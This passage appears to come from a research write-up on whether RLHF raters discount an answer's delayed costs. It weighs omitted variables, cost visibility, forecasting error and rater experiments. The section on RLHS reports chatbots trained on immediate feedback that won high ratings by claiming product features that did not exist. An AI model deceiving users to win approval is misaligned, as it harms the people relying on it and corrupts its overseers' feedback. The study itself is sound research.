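Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett call this figure the robustness value in *sensemakr*, a guide to free software for these calculations. To judge whether 15% is a lot, they compare the omitted variable with a measured one. Suppose length explains 2% of the remaining variation in the votes and 5% of the remaining variation in the coded cost. The table gives the largest bias their formulas allow for an omitted variable as strong as length, and for one three times as strong.

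| Strength of the omitted variable | Largest bias | Delayed effect | Highest D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as length | 1.8 points | 13.8 points | 0.69 |
| Three times length | 5.7 points | 17.7 points | 0.88 |

In this example, some discounting would remain even if the researcher had omitted a variable three times as important as length. Since length is the strongest style feature on Arena, that would be fairly good evidence that style doesn't explain all of the discounting. It would be weaker evidence that differences in correctness don't explain it, because correctness could easily matter more to raters than length.

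These bounds hold the immediate effect at 20 points, but an omitted variable could also inflate that estimate. If the true immediate effect were 12 points, D would be 1 even with no bias in the delayed effect. The researcher should repeat the calculation for b₀, and then for a variable that biases the two coefficients in opposite directions, which needs less strength to produce the same false discount.

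## Telling discounting apart from costs the rater did not notice or expect

Suppose the estimated D is 0.60, and no plausible coding error or omitted variable explains it. The raters may still not discount delayed costs at all. They may have missed the password in the quick import script, thought a leak unlikely, not known how to judge the risk, or expected someone else to bear the consequences.

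### Other reasons for a low weight

These reasons multiply with discounting. To a rough approximation,

bₜ / b₀ = D(t) × N × P × S

N is the share of delayed costs that raters notice, divided by the share of immediate costs that they notice. P is the same kind of ratio for how likely raters think each type of cost is, relative to its coded probability. S is the ratio for how fully raters treat each type of cost as their own. If N, P and S are each 0.85, the ratio is 0.61 even when D is 1, so three small shortfalls could produce an estimate of about 0.60 without any impatience.

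S is a particular problem because the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only playing the role of users, and some Arena visitors enter requests only to see which model handles them better. The households in Hausman's study paid for their own air conditioners and electricity, so his ratio at least described people deciding how to spend their own money.

The direction of this bias depends on which immediate costs the researcher codes, but in either case the ratio does not measure a personal time preference. A crowdworker spends time reading a long answer, so if reading time counts as an immediate cost, the model compares a cost the rater bears with one the rater only imagines, and the ratio falls. But the crowdworker will not spend fifteen minutes setting up the careful script, so that cost is imagined too. If the set-up is the immediate cost and the crowdworker ignores it, b₀ shrinks and the ratio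 rises.

Existing data allow a partial check. Some Arena prompts contain the user's own error messages or file names, which suggests the user meant to run the code. If D is much higher for those prompts than for requests that look like tests, some of the apparent discounting probably comes from raters who did not plan to use the code.

### Separating visibility from delay

The researcher can check N more directly with the visibility scores on the coding sheet, by splitting the costs into visible and hidden and estimating a coefficient for each combination of visibility and delay. The figures below are invented.

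| | Immediate costs | Costs after 30 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Hidden | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

These coefficients would arise if every rater noticed the visible costs, about 40% noticed the hidden ones, and D at 30 days was 0.90. Within each row, the coefficient for delayed costs is only about 10% lower than the one for immediate costs. The pooled ratio is much lower because 80% of the immediate costs are visible, but only 20% of the delayed ones are. The pooled coefficient is therefore 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.32, or 0.70, for immediate costs and 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.29, or 0.38, for delayed ones. A researcher who ignored visibility would report that raters discount a cost 30 days away by almost half, when they actually discount it by a tenth.

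The split is only as reliable as the visibility scores. If coders put one cost in five in the wrong row, many of the delayed costs labelled visible are really hidden, because hidden ones are so common. The ratio then falls from 0.90 to 0.65 in the visible row and from 0.91 to 0.56 in the hidden row. Most of the false discounting returns, even though the researcher appears to have controlled for visibility.

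The split also makes the estimate of D less precise. If 100 of the 500 trade-off pairs have a visible delayed cost, the 95% interval for D in the visible row runs from about 0.41 to 1.39, even with b₀ known exactly. Pooling all 500 pairs gives a narrower interval, from about 0.29 to 0.78, but it excludes the true value.

Often a rater can see a later cost only because the answer mentions it, for example by warning that a trial key will expire. Raters may reward the warning itself, which would offset part of the cost's effect on the vote and make them look less patient than they are. The researcher should therefore code such warnings separately.

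If delay and visibility never vary separately, the researcher cannot tell discounting apart from failure to notice the cost. Suppose every immediate cost is visible and every delayed cost is hidden. The researcher can then estimate only two of the four coefficients, 0.80 and 0.29, whose ratio is 0.36. That ratio fits equally well if all raters notice the delayed costs and D is 0.36, if 40% notice them and D is 0.90, or if 36% notice them and D is 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help the researcher distinguish between these explanations.

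The researcher could still report 0.36 as a lower bound on D, provided that N, P and S are at most 1. Dividing 0.36 by the share of test readers who notice the costs would give a point estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on who the readers are. If 40% of them notice, the estimate is 0.90. If readers in 2026 are warier of AI answers than the original raters were and 60% notice, it is 0.60.

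### Patient people with poor forecasts

Raters can also notice a cost without having a clear idea of its size. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that this uncertainty can look exactly like discounting. In their example, a driver sees a pothole from a distance, thinks it is small and hits it. An observer who knew its depth might conclude that the driver did not care about an impact a few seconds away.

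The people in their model do not discount at all. When they imagine a future event, their estimate equals its true value plus a random error. They know that such estimates are unreliable, so they pull each one towards the usual value of events of that kind. If the usual value is zero, the average forecast of an event's true value is too small by the factor

1 / (1 + E/V)

E is the variance of the errors, and V is the variance of the true values. The factor equals V/(V + E), the formula for the reliability of a coder's scores, except that the errors are now the rater's. Gabaix and Laibson assume that events further away are harder to imagine. If E grows in proportion to the delay, E/V can be written as at, and the factor becomes

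D(t) = 1 / (1 + at)

This is the hyperbolic discount function with a in place of k. The earlier hyperbolic curve, with a weight of 0.60 at 30 days, would therefore also fit patient raters whose error variance after a month is two-thirds of V. Like the hyperbolic discounter, they would treat the 1,000-dollar clean-up bill like 158 dollars today.

The usual value affects the forecast when it is not zero. In the pothole example, the average pothole does one unit of damage, this one does four, and swerving is as bad as two units of damage. With an error variance nine times V, drivers forecast on average 1 + (4 − 1)/10, or 1.3 units, so they stay on course. A rater who thinks that scripts from chatbots rarely cause serious trouble would underestimate the trouble from the stored password in the same way. But if the rater expects the same amount of trouble from both answers, that expectation cancels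 in the comparison, leaving only the factor 1/(1 + at).

Gabaix and Laibson also imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows the true value of every option, observes how often people choose each one and attributes any neglect of the future to time preference. They prove that this scientist would recover 1/(1 + at) as the discount function even though nobody discounts. A researcher who has coded the true costs of 50,000 comparisons is in the same position, so better coding or more votes would not correct the error.

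The shape of the curve also can't show whether a rater discounted a cost or failed to foresee it. Forecasting errors that grow in proportion to delay produce a hyperbola, and errors that grow exponentially produce exponential discounting, although Gabaix and Laibson consider that second assumption heroic. Their model also produces the preference reversals usually taken as a sign of present bias, because forecasts improve as an event comes closer.

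However, the two explanations differ in what should change people's choices. Poor forecasters should look more patient when they know the subject well, have longer to think, or face stakes high enough to make careful thought worthwhile. A fixed time preference should not vary much with the task, but Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task and very little in a foraging task with the same timing.

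A researcher could test the prediction about experience by comparing prompts from apparent experts with prompts from apparent beginners. If D is 0.90 for experienced programmers and 0.40 for beginners, the gap is more likely to come from poor forecasts or failure to notice than from impatience, unless experienced programmers also happen to be more patient. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against the forecasting explanation, because whoever codes the data has to guess expertise from the prompt.

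Another test would offer new raters a way to restrict their later choices, such as a setting that makes the assistant always write the careful script. People who know that they are present-biased may want this setting, while poor forecasters have no reason to want it, so demand for it would be evidence of present bias. Lack of demand would be hard to interpret, because present-biased people who are unaware of their bias also have no reason to want the setting.

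The distinction matters when correcting a reward model. Gabaix and Laibson argue that discounting caused by poor forecasts should not count as a true preference, because it would disappear if people were fully informed. A developer who built a D of 0.60 into an assistant might be teaching it the raters' forecasting errors.

### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Experiments on money show that errors can produce a hyperbolic pattern even when people know every amount and date. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments, for instance by finding the sum today that was worth as much to them as 50 dollars in twelve months. The same people also valued immediate payments, such as 50 dollars "shrunk" by 4% twelve times. The correct value of that payment is 50 × 0.96¹², or 30.64 dollars, and any other answer is a mistake.

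People made the same kind of error in both tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With shrinking payments, it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much, although those payments involved no delay. When Enke and colleagues fitted the usual present-bias model to the shrinking payments, they got a β of 0.85, which would normally be taken as evidence of present bias. People's answers in the two tasks correlated at 0.34 after controlling for the type of question.

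They then looked for signs of error in ordinary choices about delay, in a second experiment where 645 people said how certain they were of each valuation and answered some questions twice. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and 60% of the repeated answers differed from the first. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the discount rate fell only a tenth as steeply at longer delays as it did in the rest. Doubt and inconsistency were also associated with a steeper fall when another 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers that became valid on different dates.

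Another 302 people saw the amounts or dates written as arithmetic problems and had 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and choices became more hyperbolic. This is the strongest evidence that complexity causes the pattern, although the time limit may have contributed.

These experiments concern the shape of the discount curve and do not show that people have no time preference. The main delay tasks also used hypothetical money. But a rater comparing two scripts has a harder task than someone valuing 50 dollars in a year, because the rater must also work out the amount and the date. If coded comparisons show a steep early drop and then a flat curve, the researcher should not report this pattern as present bias without further evidence.

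Enke and colleagues found one measure of present bias that complexity did not inflate. They moved both payments four or six months into the future and kept the gap between them the same. People became slightly more patient when the delays were real, and the implied yearly discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points. The rate rose by 3.8 points with shrinking payments, so valuation errors cannot explain the fall.

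An equivalent test in preference data would use pairs in which both answers have a cost. In some pairs the costs would arrive today and in six months, and in others after one month and seven months. With the present-biased weights from the first section (β = 0.7, δ = 0.98), the later cost has 0.62 times the weight of the earlier one in the first group and 0.89 times in the second. With exponential discounting, it has 0.89 times the weight in both. Unlike Enke and colleagues, the researcher has to match the pairs on how visible the costs are, because a cost that arrives today is usually easier to see than one that arrives next month. Few datasets will contain enough matched pairs.

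### Showing old pairs to new raters

Some explanations can be told apart only by collecting new votes. The most useful experiment would randomly assign new raters to different versions of trade-off pairs from the original dataset, with each version ruling out one more explanation.

In the invented results below, the quick answer would win 69% of votes if it had no delayed cost and 50% if the cost counted fully. It originally won 62%. Each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

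| What the new raters see | They had missed the cost | They had misjudged its size or likelihood | They discount it | They expect someone else to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pair | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| The pair with the cost pointed out | 50% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Also its size and probability | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| The same cost, but arriving today | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
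| The same cost, paid by the rater | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the share drops as soon as the cost is pointed out, the retrospective estimate reflected whether raters noticed the cost, and the researcher should not call it a discount. A drop in the third row suggests that raters forecast the cost poorly. Only a drop in the fourth row supports the original interpretation, that raters discount delayed costs. Real results would probably show small drops at several steps, which would let the researcher estimate roughly how much each explanation contributes. About 250 independent votes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 62% to 50%.

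The first row is a check on the new raters. If they choose the quick answer much less often than the original raters did, they are a poor substitute, and results from the other rows may not apply to the old votes. The last row requires a real cost. Researchers could, for instance, have raters choose between fifteen minutes of dull work today and an hour of it next month.

A note about the password may also change votes because it shows raters what the researcher cares about. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a display shifted people's choices. The researchers taught 179 people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One group saw how many points each route had earned, another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play,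 and a third saw neither. The scoring rules were the same for everyone and nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but those who saw a number tended more towards the route that did better on it.

The wording of the question had a smaller effect. In another experiment, with nine people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path had "better immediate outcomes" and another which path they preferred. The first group put slightly more weight on the points earned within the path. New raters should therefore answer the same question as the original raters. To reduce the influence of the note, the researcher can attach notes of similar length to both answers, so that raters read about the set-up time as well as the password. In a separate control group, the notes should mention only trivial facts. If the share of votes for the quick answer also drops in that group,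 part of the effect comes from having a note at all.

### Changing only the delay

The fourth row of that table moves a cost to today. A fuller version of the experiment would use several delays and leave everything else in the answer unchanged. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses a similar design for a different purpose. Annotators read the same conversation with three different time gaps before the user's last message, and decided whether an AI agent should use a tool to get fresh information or answer directly. Since information goes out of date, anyone who chose the tool after a short gap but a direct answer after a much longer one was inconsistent.

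The email script from earlier suits this design, since the choice is between half an hour of registration today and a trial key that will take an hour to replace later. The trial answer always states when the key expires, and only that date changes between versions (tomorrow, in 30 days or in 180 days). The prompt should also say that the user will need the report every week for a year. Otherwise a rater might choose the trial key in the 180-day version because the user may no longer need the report by then.

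As before, the trial key would win 31% of the votes if raters did not discount and 46% if D was 0.60. It would win 35% if D was 0.90. Suppose the old comparisons gave a D of 0.60 at 30 days. A share near 46% in the 30-day version would support that figure, at least for software. A share near 35% would suggest that most of the apparent discounting came from raters who had not seen or understood the later cost.

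Even this experiment cannot separate time preference from the kind of error that Enke and colleagues found. Asking raters how sure they are of each choice would help, because if the votes change with the delay only among unsure raters, complexity is the more likely explanation. Showing each rater all three dates would reveal inconsistent answers, but it would make the experiment's purpose obvious, so most raters should see only one date.

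### Showing raters what happened next

Another approach is to let people judge an answer after they know its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In its main example, a shopper asks a chatbot which of three products has a feature they need, such as 8K resolution in a television. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the conversation immediately. RLHS collects the feedback only after a language model has simulated what the shopper buys and whether it meets the requirement. The chatbot cannot improve its score by raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what it claimed about the product.

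Language models also played the shoppers during training. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had it, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. One small model trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect satisfaction ratings but an average score of −0.71, partly because it claimed features the products did not have. When the model was trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome, its average score was 0.18.

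Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 paid participants, who played shoppers in ten scenarios. Each participant rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Purchase score | Regret rate |
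|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Participants first rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one led to much worse purchases. Discounting cannot explain this, because the bad outcome was only minutes away: the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. Participants gave the outcome no weight because they did not know about it. This is the clearest evidence here that immediate feedback can leave out a cost even when raters are not impatient.

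The study does not show how often this happens in public preference datasets. Its product features were hidden by design, and one chatbot had learned to misdescribe them, whereas the password in the import script is visible to anyone who knows to look for it. The participants were also shopping for imaginary products, so the study does not test how people judge costs they will actually bear.

A researcher could adapt the method to old comparisons by showing new raters a short simulated account of the year after each script. If every account ended with a leaked password, raters would react to a certain loss rather than the coded 3.5% risk. Drawing outcomes at random with that probability would solve this, but only about 35 of 1,000 raters would then read about a leak. Stating the odds in words needs fewer people but tests raters' forecasts less directly. If simulated outcomes change the votes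 much more than an accurate description of the risk does, raters may have understood the risk in principle without grasping what a leak would be like.

### Asking people who acted on the answer

Real outcomes would be more convincing than simulated ones. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to collect users' judgements after real outcomes. BITE prompts users to rate a chatbot's answer soon after the conversation. It then checks for a later email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a request for travel advice. When it finds one, it shows the user the old exchange and prompts them for a new rating. Users can decide each time whether to share their browsing history for the period in between.

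Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them, with an average change of −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 cases, but in both directions. Since Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities and only trust had a p-value below 0.05, the result could easily be due to chance.

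The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe and found that it was unclear and made too little food. Both learned something they did not know when they first judged the answer, which fits the visibility explanation. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may also have influenced the second ratings, and an email does not prove that anyone acted on the advice. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and two days is too short for most of the costs in the coding sheet to appear.

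A study of discounting would need a longer follow-up and a different question. Users would choose between two answers, act on one, and say months later whether they would make the same choice again. They would also write down at the start what they expect to go wrong and how likely it is. Without that record, regret is ambiguous, because a user who never noticed the password will regret the quick script when it causes trouble, but so will a present-biased user who knew the risk. If most people who regret their choice had failed to predict the problem, the retrospective D mainly reflects poor foresight. If they had predicted it accurately and chosen the quick script anyway, the case for real discounting is much stronger.

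Even a large follow-up study would only measure the results of advice that people took. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. Users who report back will therefore tend to have received persuasive answers, whose later costs may be harder to notice. Randomly assigning people to follow one of the two answers would avoid this problem for harmless tasks, but it would be unethical for serious medical or financial decisions.

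### What response times could add

The time a rater takes to vote might also show whether a cost affected the decision. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. People tend to choose sooner when the difference in value between the options is larger. Without response times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

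Echenique and colleagues show that choices alone are not enough to recover the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree. Adding response times makes this possible if all raters have the same threshold. They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. With 5,000 of these choices, the estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the average of the individual preferences, on a measure where 1 means that the relative weights on money and delay match perfectly. The improvement over the Bradley-Terry estimate, which levelled off at about 0.994, was consistent but small.

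An earlier paper from the same group, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), estimated discount factors for 100 people with and without response times. For almost 90% of them, the estimate was higher with response times included, so choices alone had made them look slightly too impatient.

Response times could in principle also separate raters who missed a cost from raters who discounted it. Suppose the quick script leads by 0.80 in log-odds before its delayed cost is counted. It wins 62% of the votes if 60% of raters miss the cost and the rest give it a weight of 0.72, but also if every rater sees the cost and gives it a weight of 0.30. In the first case, the raters who missed the cost have an easier choice and should decide faster.

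The difference is only about 1%, however. In the drift-diffusion model, the average decision time is proportional to tanh(L/2)/(L/2), where L is the log-odds. This gives 0.970 for the group in which most raters missed the cost and 0.980 for the group in which everyone discounted it. Detecting this difference would take tens of thousands of votes even under ideal conditions. With real answers, differences in reading speed would probably hide it, and a crowdworker in a hurry may have a lower decision threshold than a volunteer with a real problem.

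A simpler use of response times is more promising. A rater who votes eight seconds after a forty-line script appears has almost certainly not read the line with the password. If later costs have little weight in fast votes but nearly full weight in slow ones, the fast raters probably missed them. If the weight is also low in slow votes, discounting becomes more plausible, although some of those raters may not have understood what they read. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, so this check requires new votes with response times recorded.
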